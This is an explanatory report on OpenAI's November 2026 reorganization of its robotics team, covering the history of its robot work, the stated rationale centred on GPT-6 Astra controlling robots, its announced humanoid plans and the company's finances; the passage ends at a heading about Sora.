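# OpenAI's robot hardware after its robotics engineers moved to Greg Brockman's Applied organization

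## What OpenAI changed in November 2026 and what came before

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has worked on robots on and off since 2016, and for much of that time it had a separate robotics team. In November 2026 the company disbanded that team and divided its staff between the main research team and the Applied organization, which reports to OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman.

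OpenAI was developing a humanoid robot at the time and was still advertising for engineers to work on robot parts. The effect of the move on that robot is unclear because OpenAI has said little in public. OpenAI says that general-purpose models, which are trained for language, code and images rather than specifically for robots, can now control robots, so a separate team slows the work down. Another reading is that OpenAI is cutting a side project because of its heavy losses. There is also a concern that a robot's body and the model that controls it may need to be developed by the same people working closely together, and OpenAI has just put the two kinds of work in different divisions.

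### Who moved where

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported in Fortune on 13 November 2026 that OpenAI had divided its robotics staff between two organizations, and OpenAI confirmed this to the magazine. The robotics research team joined the company's main research team, under Chief Research Officer Mark Chen. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the Applied organization, under Brockman. A spokesperson told Fortune that robotics remained a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision, and that the company made the move because general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had succeeded at controlling robots.

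A day after the decision, OpenAI had still not disclosed how it would divide budget, staff and computing power, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also had not said what would happen to its data-collection laboratory or its prototype robots. OpenAI has not said how many people moved, though the whole company had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to the technology publication The Information. It has not named the person who now leads the robot hardware work, so it is unclear whether that person reports directly to Brockman or sits several levels below him.

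The date of the move is also unknown. OpenAI probably decided on it after booking a booth at CoRL, an academic conference on robot learning held in Austin that week, and before the conference opened. OpenAI's booth, number 208, was on the floor plan but empty when Fortune visited. Guanya Shi, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University whom the magazine interviewed, had already heard about the reorganization. It is not known when OpenAI booked the booth.

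OpenAI kept its robotics job advertisements up. David Schnurr, an engineer at the company, responded to the news on X by saying that robotics research was continuing and that 15 robotics positions were open, according to 钟 (2026), *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*. The article compares that number with more than 800 vacancies across OpenAI. On 14 November, 凤凰网 checked the careers page and found openings for on-board computing, control software, and motors and actuators. These openings are some evidence that hardware work continued after the move, but weak evidence about funding, since a company can leave an advertisement up for weeks at no cost and may not update its careers page within a day of a reorganization.

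### The Applied organization

OpenAI has published no chart of the Applied organization. Its name and Brockman's other duties suggest that it is the product side of the company, which turns models into things people use and pay for, while the research side trains the models. OpenAI formerly had a division with a similar name, Applications, and Brockman took over much of it during 2026, but the company has not said that the two are the same.

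Fidji Simo, former chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, led Applications. When she took up the post in August 2025, the chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief product officer and head of software engineering were to work under her, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI leadership reshuffle* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Brockman later told reporters that he had spent that year concentrating on computing power and what he called "model execution", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

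Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 and Brockman stepped in for her on product. OpenAI then made this permanent. It merged ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the programming interface it sells to outside developers into one product organization under him, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. In July Simo stepped down for health reasons but stayed on as an adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI did not intend to replace her, and that Brockman was now the company's second-in-command. It also relayed a Bloomberg report that Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon would share Simo's responsibilities. If that is right, Brockman inherited only part of Applications, so "Applied" may not be the old division under a shorter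 name.

In August, Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, also announced their departures, both in the same week. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) described Brockman as gathering operating responsibility around himself. The reporter Hayden Field listed his duties on a podcast that month, in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. The list covers product strategy, the arm that scales up the company's computing, the core product and platform, core infrastructure, advertising, data science, growth, and all of OpenAI's consumer products, including ChatGPT, health, commerce and personal finance.

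Almost everything on that list is software or the data centers that run it. So the robotics engineers have joined an organization that most likely ships ChatGPT, Codex and access to OpenAI's models, and that has no robot product.

OpenAI's other hardware engineers may or may not have moved with the robotics team. They work on consumer devices, in a group that grew out of io Products, a startup founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. OpenAI agreed to buy io in 2025 for $6.5 billion. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the group had more than 400 employees in its own building across town from OpenAI's headquarters, with Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president, as chief hardware officer. The wording of Fortune's two articles is easy to confuse: Forlini and Herrera call the device staff "the OpenAI hardware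 group", while Shao writes of "applied robotics and hardware teams" that moved to Brockman. Since OpenAI was answering a question about its robotics team, Shao's phrase most naturally means the people who build robot hardware, and there is no sign that the device group moved with them.

Public information does not show whether the device group was already inside Applied. In 2025 it was outside Simo's division and close to the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's reporting that August, as summarized by brainai-pro.pages.dev, listed Peter Welinder, then vice president for consumer hardware, among Altman's direct reports. *OpenAI reportedly poaching Apple talent to build first consumer device*, in Tom's Hardware, described Tan as reporting directly to Altman too. Field's list of Brockman's duties, a year later, includes no devices. The only evidence that the group was inside Applied is an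 interview, covered in Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026) for Android Authority, in which Brockman discussed a "family of devices" that OpenAI was preparing. A company president can speak for any part of the company, so the interview does not establish who runs the group.

The older evidence makes it somewhat more likely that the device group still reports to Altman. That group has people who have taken products through mass manufacture, and its first product, according to one press account that Forlini and Herrera cite, resembles a home speaker with moving mechanical parts. Robot engineers could share the group's suppliers, test equipment and specialists in small motors more easily if they were in the same division, since otherwise they would have to arrange it through the company's top executives.

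### The first team and the parts of a robot

OpenAI has been interested in robots almost since its founding. A 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That year OpenAI also released Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. In 2017 it released Roboschool, a robot simulator. OpenAI wanted a robot to learn in simulation, where many trials can run at once without damaging hardware, and then to transfer the learned behavior to a physical machine.

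The best-known result was Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in 2018 to turn a block in its grip to a new orientation. This is harder than it looks because the fingers must move together, press in the right places and recover when the block slips.

A hand of this kind shows how the parts of a robot work together. Sensors, such as cameras and gauges in the joints, measure where the fingers and the block are. A policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement, uses those measurements to choose a target, such as bending the index finger by ten degrees. A low-level controller, which is fast software on the robot itself, compares the actual position of each joint with its target many times a second and corrects the difference. It does this through actuators, the units that move the joints. An actuator is usually a motor with gears, some sensors of its own and a means of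 cooling. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

The policy and the low-level controller work at different speeds. A policy for slow work at a table can run slowly, but a humanoid on two legs starts to fall in a fraction of a second, so the software that keeps it upright has to react within milliseconds, whatever the policy is doing.

OpenAI's advance with Dactyl was in the policy. On 15 October 2019 the company showed the hand manipulating a Rubik's Cube. The researchers had trained in simulation, where they kept changing the friction, the masses of objects and the properties of the hand so that the policy could cope with unforeseen conditions in the physical world. They called this method automatic domain randomization. In the demonstration they put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and pushed at it with a stuffed giraffe. The hand made mistakes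 but carried on. As 宋 points out, a separate algorithm worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy only had to carry them out with the fingers.

The reorganization of November 2026 divided OpenAI's robotics staff somewhere between the policy and the actuators. Researchers who work on how a robot decides what to do went to Chen, and engineers who build the moving parts went to Brockman. The low-level controller falls between the two because it is software that engineers must write and tune for a particular set of motors and limbs. OpenAI has not said which side took it. "Applied robotics" could also cover the staff who record training examples, or those who would one day install robots for customers.

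According to *Bye Bye Bots*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI closed its first robotics team in October 2020, not long after the cube. The public found out the following year, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast from the AI-tools company Weights & Biases. An OpenAI representative then confirmed it, according to the news site ForkLog.

Zaremba's main reason was data. Robots have to produce their own training examples, which takes machines, floor space and time. The machines break, and what a policy learned on one robot hand may be of little use on another. Text was already available on the internet in enormous quantities. OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, and according to ForkLog, Zaremba said the robotics work lacked some components needed for that goal. According to Shao, he also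 thought other methods would reach it more efficiently. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, made the argument more persuasive inside the company by showing that more training on text kept producing more ability.

### The second team, 2024 to May 2026

For the next few years, OpenAI took part in robotics mainly through other companies. In March 2023 it led an investment round in 1X, a Norwegian robot maker. In February 2024 it invested in Figure, an American humanoid robot company, and agreed to supply it with models. Figure ended that partnership a year later.

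OpenAI also began rebuilding its own robotics team in 2024. In *OpenAI revives robotics team, aiming for collaboration in the robotics industry*, Chang and Chen cited a Forbes report that the new team was about two months old. They also described a job posting, which OpenAI confirmed, telling applicants they would be among the team's first members.

In November 2024 Caitlin Kalinowski joined OpenAI to lead both robotics and consumer hardware, at least on paper. She had previously worked on hardware at Apple and on Meta's Orion augmented-reality glasses. It is unclear how long she led both areas. The io purchase brought in Tan as chief hardware officer in 2025, and by August of that year Welinder was vice president for consumer hardware, so Kalinowski's job had probably narrowed to robots by then.

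During her tenure, OpenAI's ambitions shifted from models toward hardware. By early 2025 its job advertisements mentioned sensors and mechanical structures. In February 2025 the company started to build a laboratory in San Francisco to record the kind of data that Zaremba had complained was missing. According to 凤凰网, which drew on a January 2026 Business Insider investigation, the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size and employed about 100 data collectors in three shifts. They worked by teleoperation, steering robots from a distance while the system recorded what happened. Each operator moved a 3D-printed controller called GELLO, and a robot arm made by Franka followed its movements. The first tasks were as simple as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later ones included folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. OpenAI was planning a second site in Richmond, California.

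The laboratory had one machine that looked something like a humanoid, but most of the known activity in early 2026 was recording the movements of robot arms that another company had designed.

Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, according to 宋. She had been in the job for about sixteen months. Because she resigned over military contracts, her departure is poor evidence that the robot program was in trouble, but it left the hardware side without the executive OpenAI had hired to run it.

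In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to 凤凰网, that Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into independent businesses that could raise money from outside investors. OpenAI did not go through with the plan, partly because accounting rules might have required it to keep the businesses' assets, profits and losses in its consolidated accounts. The plan would have separated both groups from the rest of the company, a more drastic change than the one in November, when OpenAI moved its robotics engineers and, as far as is publicly known, left the device group where it was.

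On 31 May, Altman announced on X that OpenAI Robotics was hiring. He wrote that the team had grown over the previous year out of world-simulation research under Aditya Ramesh. World simulation means training a model to predict how a scene will change. OpenAI's best-known product of that type was Sora, which generated video. The post came with 19 vacancies, by 宋's count, and was the team's first public appearance under that name.

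OpenAI's second robotics team existed well before this post, though some coverage of the November reorganization treats the post as its founding. 宋 writes that OpenAI dissolved a robotics team only 166 days after founding it, which is the time from the post on 31 May to 13 November. But Altman was recruiting for an existing team, which he said had taken a year to form. Forbes had reported a new robotics team in 2024, and even counting from the last day of that year, the second team ran for more than 22 months. 宋's own history of the company mentions the 2024 recruitment, Kalinowski's arrival and the laboratory, all of which came well before the post.

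A narrower version of the claim may still be true. The hardware work that Kalinowski led and the research that Ramesh led seem to have started separately, and OpenAI has never explained when or how it joined them. The combined team, with one name and one leader, may have been only months old when the company split it again.

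## Why OpenAI says the move speeds robotics up, and which robots it has announced

OpenAI reorganized its robotics staff to build robots faster, a spokesperson said after Fortune asked about the team. One of the company's engineers also replied briefly on X. Between May and September 2026, Altman had already described plans for infrastructure robots, a humanoid, a demonstration in 2027 and, eventually, a personal robot for everyone.

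### What the spokesperson told Fortune

The spokesperson said robotics remained a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision, but that statement commits the company to little in the next year or two. OpenAI's 2016 research plan included a housework robot, but the company closed its first robotics team four years later.

The spokesperson also portrayed the reorganization as a sign of commitment to robotics. According to 钟, OpenAI moved the researchers because it now thinks general embodied intelligence will arrive sooner that way. Embodied intelligence is AI that controls a machine that acts in the physical world, such as a robot, a driverless car or a drone. The reports of this prediction give no dates, so people outside the company can't check it against a schedule.

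OpenAI told Fortune that it remained committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world. A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of work, unlike a factory arm that repeats one weld. OpenAI had the same aim before the move. In an advertisement for a laboratory technician, online in September 2026, it described its robotics team as "focused on unlocking general-purpose robotics". In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI did not say who would build the robots. It could build them itself or supply models to other manufacturers, as it once agreed to do for Figure.

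Some of the stronger language in the coverage is Fortune's own. Shao writes that the team was "disbanded", while OpenAI says it reassigned the staff. Shao also writes that the AI industry is increasingly betting that models built for language, code and vision can control robots too, so companies no longer need separate teams to build specialized robot models. OpenAI's spokesperson reportedly made a narrower claim, that general-purpose models could be applied directly to robots, which does not rule out specialized software elsewhere in the machine.

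### From video models to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's technical reason for the move is that its researchers changed their minds during 2026 about what kind of model should control a robot. At the start of the year, the spokesperson said, they assumed the best approach was to build on video models such as Sora. To make a realistic clip of a cup sliding off a table, a model has to predict roughly how the cup will fall. It therefore picks up some implicit knowledge of how physical objects behave, which a robot also needs.

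A video model outputs pictures, so it cannot move a robot by itself. One common solution is to have the model generate a video of the robot completing a task, then train a second model to work out which joint movements would produce that video. Developers can also use the video model as a simulator to train the robot's control policy. Large video models are slow, so developers may then distill the result by training a smaller, faster model to imitate the large one.

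It is unclear which of these methods OpenAI had in mind. 宋 writes that the company skipped a step that involved distilling an internal video model, which suggests distillation was part of the plan.

The plan also helps explain why OpenAI had a separate robotics team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the team grew out of a world-simulation program that also took in the Sora team after OpenAI shut down its video app. If robots were going to run on a descendant of Sora, it made sense to keep the robot researchers with the video researchers and apart from the people training ChatGPT's models.

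GPT-6 Astra weakened that argument. A general-purpose model can control a robot without generating video. It receives camera images and an instruction, then writes the robot's next action as text or code, which other software converts into motion. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in a simulated test by the chip company Nvidia, an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 51.0% for specialized robot models.

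OpenAI changed course within a few months. On 31 May, Altman was still presenting the robotics team as the successor to the world-simulation program. Nvidia published its result in October, and OpenAI had reorganized the team by 13 November. OpenAI probably did not wait for Nvidia's result, since it could test Astra on its own robots before releasing the model.

Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon took the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem". On this view, robotics is one more use for a generally intelligent model, like the coding, law and finance tools these models already power. Shi was interpreting the company from outside, but Shao writes that OpenAI's answers seemed to confirm this view.

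宋 makes a similar argument from the company's history, saying that OpenAI tends to absorb a separate project into its main work once it decides that general-purpose models will soon be able to do the same job, even if the project looks promising to outsiders. 宋's other example is Sora. OpenAI kept the Sora researchers and closed the app, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone hoping to buy an OpenAI robot.

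The phrase "directly applied to robotics" also covers several arrangements. Astra might only decide the order of the steps in a task and leave the movements to another program, or it might act as the policy and choose the movements itself. Either way, the robot would still need a low-level controller, because a model running in a distant data center cannot correct a joint within milliseconds. O'Shei raises this problem of delay and argues that data centers may suit high-level planning, but control loops and safety functions have to run on the robot.

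When OpenAI engineer David Schnurr posted on X about the company's open robotics jobs, another user asked whether OpenAI really meant to use Astra for physical control. Schnurr did not reply, according to 钟. The answer affects how much computing power the robot must carry on board and how much control software the hardware engineers still have to write.

### How the move could save time

The public statements do not explain in detail why merging the research teams would speed up robotics, but there is a plausible argument. If the best available policy for a robot is a general-purpose model, the people who train that model can improve it most, because they choose the training data and decide which abilities to measure. A separate robotics team would receive the model after training and could adapt it to a robot, but would have little influence over what it had learned. Inside Chen's team,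 robotics researchers could add robot recordings or exercises in judging distance to the next round of training. They could also object to a change that made the model better at coding but worse at handling objects.

A robotics team that trained its own model would need a large share of OpenAI's computing power, and its model might fall behind whenever the company released a stronger general-purpose one. 凤凰网 similarly reports that OpenAI made the move so its robotics research could draw on the latest progress in general-purpose models.

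The new approach may also ease the shortage of robot data, which was Zaremba's main reason for closing the first team. A general-purpose model has already learned from text and pictures that bread goes into the slots of a toaster, so it should need fewer recordings of robot arms making toast than a model without that knowledge. Recordings would still help with things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a slice of bread.

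If this is right, the events of 2020 and 2026 are less alike than they look. OpenAI stopped its robotics work in 2020 because language models seemed a better route to artificial general intelligence. It says in 2026 that the successors of those models have made robots easier to build, and the researchers are supposed to keep working on them.

The comparison with coding has limits, because a coding model can easily run its program, read the error message and try again, while a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake. According to O'Shei, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake pointed out that robotics companies working on factory floors collect site-specific physical data that general datasets cannot reproduce. If such data proves decisive, OpenAI will need robots at customers' sites as well as a better model, and merging research teams will not provide those robots.

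OpenAI's explanation also covers only half of the move. Astra's success is a good reason to put robotics researchers with the people who train Astra, but it gives little reason to put the engineers who design motors and gears in the Applied organization, because a better model does not make an actuator lighter or cheaper. OpenAI may believe that hardware engineers will work faster beside people who ship products, or it may have had no better place for them once the researchers had left. The reported statements do not support one explanation over the other.

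### Robots for infrastructure, a humanoid and "other form factors"

Altman wrote in *OpenAI Robotics is Hiring*, his X post of 31 May 2026, that OpenAI's short-term focus was on "robots to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure". He was looking for engineers who could help "program and manufacture" robots, so OpenAI evidently meant to make machines as well as models. eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* concluded that the immediate work was closer to job sites than to homes.

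The post did not name a trade, a task or a customer. A robot that supports an electrician could be a humanoid that pulls cable or a wheeled cart that carries tools, which share very little hardware. "Our future infrastructure" could mean society's roads and power lines or the data centers that OpenAI itself needs.

Altman's comments on the Sources podcast made the second meaning more likely. Sources' *Trailer* announced the episode for 1 September. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, he answered "Both", according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. He said industrial infrastructure and manufacturing would come before homes.

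These remarks commit OpenAI to an order of priorities but hardly to a product. Mossalgue writes in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that the sequence from infrastructure robots to personal robots is unconfirmed as a product roadmap. She adds that potential users of the infrastructure robots would need to know which jobs a robot completes, how often a person has to step in, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. OpenAI has not published such figures for a robot of its own.

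OpenAI has committed more firmly to a humanoid. According to Mossalgue, Heath (2026) reported on 26 August that the company would "definitely" make humanoid robots, in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a set of interviews for TIME. Altman said on the podcast, "We will definitely do a humanoid." The two statements are probably not independent confirmations, because Heath also runs Sources and spoke to Altman for both.

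Altman favors the human shape because people have built their homes, workplaces and tools to suit human bodies. "Matching that form factor seems good," he said, according to an India Today report cited in bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). This argument, common in the industry, explains why a humanoid would be useful in many places, but it does not show that a humanoid is the best machine for any particular job. A data center is also one of the few workplaces that a company can design around its robots from the start.

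He also told the podcast that OpenAI would make "other form factors", meaning robots of other shapes, and the technician advertisement mentioned a broad range of them. OpenAI could therefore begin with a simpler machine, such as an arm on a wheeled base, and build the humanoid later without breaking its word.

Altman declined to describe the humanoid's physical design and said it was "less important than really figuring out the brain that makes the robot work". By "brain" he meant the AI models that interpret sensor data and plan movements. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*, took Altman's comments for Engadget to mean that the brain is harder to create than the body.

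The November reorganization is consistent with that ranking, since OpenAI justified it entirely by progress on the brain. If the body is the easier part, the hardware engineers can finish it in a product division without much help from researchers. But managers who think the body is easier may also be tempted to buy one from another company when money is short.

Citing a Forbes article, humanoid.guide wrote that OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner for the humanoid, and had not said what its first job would be or who would assemble it. Koetsier, who wrote the Forbes article, confirms the lack of prototypes and shipping dates in a summary, *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*. OpenAI has not announced a price either. Altman has committed only to OpenAI making at least one humanoid robot at some point. The podcast remark implies that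 OpenAI wants its own hardware as well as a model for other companies' robots, which goes further than the spokesperson's phrase about general-purpose robots.

### The 2027 demonstration and the personal robot

Altman has given only one date for an OpenAI robot. "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027," he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, in an interview on 11 September (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

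iXBT's *Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее* (2026) published a fuller version in Russian two days after the interview. He expected the demonstration to be really great, but did not think robots would be walking the streets until several years after it. iXBT noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the robot's appearance, specifications, purpose or release date.

This is a modest commitment. Altman said "I think" and gave a whole year as the window. He did not mention a humanoid in the quoted words, though iXBT and Shao both take him to mean one, presumably from the context of the conversation. He also did not say there what the robot will do or whether it will work without a person steering it. OpenAI could meet the target with one rehearsed task in its own laboratory, which would show little about whether the company could manufacture the robot.

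GPT-6 Astra was already OpenAI's latest public model when Altman made the forecast, according to the interview transcript, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). So he had probably seen some of what Astra could do with robots when he named 2027, and the date does not depend on the video-model plan that OpenAI later said it had dropped. But he made the forecast while the robotics team was still intact. If the reorganization speeds up the work, the demonstration should come in 2027 or earlier, and a delay into 2028 would count against OpenAI's explanation.

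His other remarks on timing roughly agree with this one. In May 2025 HOLA! reported that he thought the world had not yet had its "humanoid robots moment", and that it would feel like science fiction when several robots walked past people on the street. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, he estimated in a podcast interview in the summer of 2026 that robotics was two to three years from a moment comparable to the launch of ChatGPT, which would put it in 2028 or 2029.

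He also argued that ChatGPT had its effect because anybody could try it, and that robotics would need a similar moment, in which a person gives a command and watches a robot do something difficult. The 2027 demonstration would be a preliminary step by that standard, since people would presumably be watching a robot that OpenAI had prepared. Letting the public give the commands would require robots that work reliably with strangers, and OpenAI would probably need a fair number of these robots.

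The personal robot is the most distant of the plans. In the post of 31 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI hoped everybody would eventually own "a personal robot doing anything they need". By late August he went further, telling TIME that everyone should eventually have one. He gave no date in either case, and The Decoder judged the goal to be many years away. "Anything they need" would include cooking, lifting an elderly person out of bed and repairing a pipe, which require very different hands, strength and safety systems. The phrase is too broad to serve as a specification, so it is better evidence of how large a market Altman hopes for than of what OpenAI is designing.

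### What OpenAI repeated after the move

All of these statements about particular robots came before the reorganization. They can seem more recent because several articles about the humanoid appeared in mid-October, weeks before Fortune's report. The bdnews24.com article of 20 October, for example, presents the humanoid as news, but its quotations come from the Sources podcast and the Fortune interview, both from the first half of September or earlier. The quotations therefore don't show that Altman renewed the promise shortly before OpenAI split the team.

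In November the spokesperson restated OpenAI's broadest aim, to bring general-purpose robots into the world. That aim is consistent with every robot Altman had described, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to building any of them. Shao's article mentions the humanoid and the 2027 target as background, as things OpenAI "has said". This is some evidence that both plans survived, since Shao was in contact with the company and would probably have reported a cancellation. A new commitment from OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

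OpenAI's account of what drives its progress changed. In May, Altman wrote that progress was rapid and rested on "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research", meaning that the people developing the robot's body and the people developing the machine learning (ML) model each adjust their work to suit the other's. In November, the spokesperson credited general-purpose models, which OpenAI had not designed around any particular body. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the work, but OpenAI has separated the two groups whose collaboration Altman praised less than six months earlier.

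By moving the robotics engineers under Brockman, one of its most powerful executives, OpenAI showed that it still wanted hardware engineers. Brockman had also promoted the team's work on X on the day of Altman's recruitment post, in *OpenAI Robotics is making rapid progress towards building AI* (Brockman, 2026). But the team's place in a product division does not mean that a product is close, and it does not show how many engineers will stay on robots, how much they can spend or when they have to deliver.

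The easiest robot product for the Applied organization may be a model that controls other companies' robots. Brockman's staff already sell outside developers access to OpenAI's models, and if Astra can control robots, they could sell the same access to robot manufacturers. That would fit the strategy Altman described in the summer podcast, in which OpenAI concentrates on supplying cheap and abundant intelligence and lets others build applications with it, though it would fit less well with his promise of a humanoid.

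Brockman's part of the company may also have a use for OpenAI's own robots. He oversees the arm that expands OpenAI's computing, and the first robots Altman announced were for infrastructure, apparently including data centers. If those robots are meant for OpenAI's own sites, the engineers now have the same boss as the people who would use them first. They could test early machines there without setting a price, finding an outside buyer or making the robots safe enough for a home. Unlike the success of GPT-6 Astra, such a plan would give the engineers a practical reason to be in the Applied organization, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

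## The case that the move is a retreat to save money

OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue in the quarter before it broke up the robotics team. Robotics was a plausible place to cut, because it earned nothing and a humanoid would need years of spending before OpenAI could sell one. On this reading, GPT-6 Astra's success gave OpenAI a respectable reason to close a team that was hard to justify to investors.

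Several writers come close to this view. Shao writes that the reorganization came while OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs and concentrate on a few core products, but does not say that the pressure caused it. O’Shei can see why OpenAI would consolidate its research "while paring back capital costs before an IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). 宋 presents OpenAI's losses and planned IPO as background, but writes that the decision was not an impulsive or panicked retreat. None of them claims that OpenAI has quietly given up on building robots, but its finances make that possibility worth taking seriously.

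### How much money OpenAI is losing

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $10 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report on documents for investors. Over the same period, the adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Because revenue grew faster, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

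The $10.9 billion loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it gives the loss of about $13.5 billion cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), so the larger number in the December coverage describes the same quarter and does not show a further decline. OpenAI's rival Anthropic lost $567 million in that quarter.

On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds its cash income, at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. OpenAI had burned $8 billion in 2025 and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. In February, it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. Spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, when OpenAI reorganized its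 robot work.

Raising money also became harder. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered the target to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Borrowing is expensive too, because the major agencies have not given OpenAI a credit rating. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI might list its shares before the end of the year, but the company now plans to list them in the first half of 2027.

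OpenAI's newest revenue figures are worse. At the end of November, its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising was growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

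OpenAI could not have known all of this when it broke up the team, although its executives would have seen spending climb well before the press did. The December figures are more useful for judging how much pressure robot budgets will face in 2027.

OpenAI is not about to run out of money, however. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and 杨 reports a cash reserve of more than $100 billion at the end of September. Either sum would cover more than two years of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

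The robotics team was also probably a tiny part of the burn. OpenAI has not disclosed the team's cost, but even 300 people at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than 1% of the $45 billion burn. 杨 names computing contracts and hardware development as the main drains on cash, and gives a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device as examples of the hardware. OpenAI expects the computing contracts to cost about $750 billion in total by 2030.

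If OpenAI is saving money on robots, most of the savings would have to come later. A company that wants to mass-produce humanoids must pay for molds, test equipment, large orders of motors and a production line before it sells any. OpenAI can avoid those costs by delaying the robot, without dismissing anyone now. Investors may also care less about the cost of the robotics team than about whether OpenAI's leaders are focused on products that make money.

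### Who gave the order to drop "side quests"

Shao writes that Altman told OpenAI "last year" (2025) to abandon "side quests". Reports from the time attribute the phrase to Fidji Simo, then head of the Applications division, and date it to March 2026.

Simo told employees at a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal story of 16 March. She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. The Information also reported the speech, which Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* dates to the week before the two stories appeared.

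Altman had given a similar order in December 2025, when he declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he told the company to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. Shao probably combined Altman's order with Simo's phrase, and 宋 also credits Altman with an instruction to cut all side quests.

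The two orders had different consequences for a long project such as a humanoid. Altman's was a pause, at least at first. Advertising was among the plans he delayed, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Simo set no end date. She told staff that leaders including Altman and Mark Chen were looking at which areas to give lower priority (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, Reuters). Chen, who had to help choose what to scale back in March, absorbed the robotics researchers, a separate team, in November.

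It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders counted robotics as a side quest. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* lists the robotics program alongside the Atlas web browser, ChatGPT Health, consumer devices and the talk show TBPN, but the list is Built In's own, and the published extracts from Simo's speech do not mention robots. Simo herself announced the purchase of TBPN at the start of April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), so her instruction did not stop OpenAI from taking on new projects outside its main business.

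Altman's recruitment post of 31 May is better evidence. He publicly advertised for robot engineers about two and a half months after the speech, so OpenAI evidently did not apply the instruction to robotics at first. If OpenAI did apply it in November, something had changed in between. Both likely causes, the rising cash burn and the success of GPT-6 Astra, fall in that period.

### What happened to Sora

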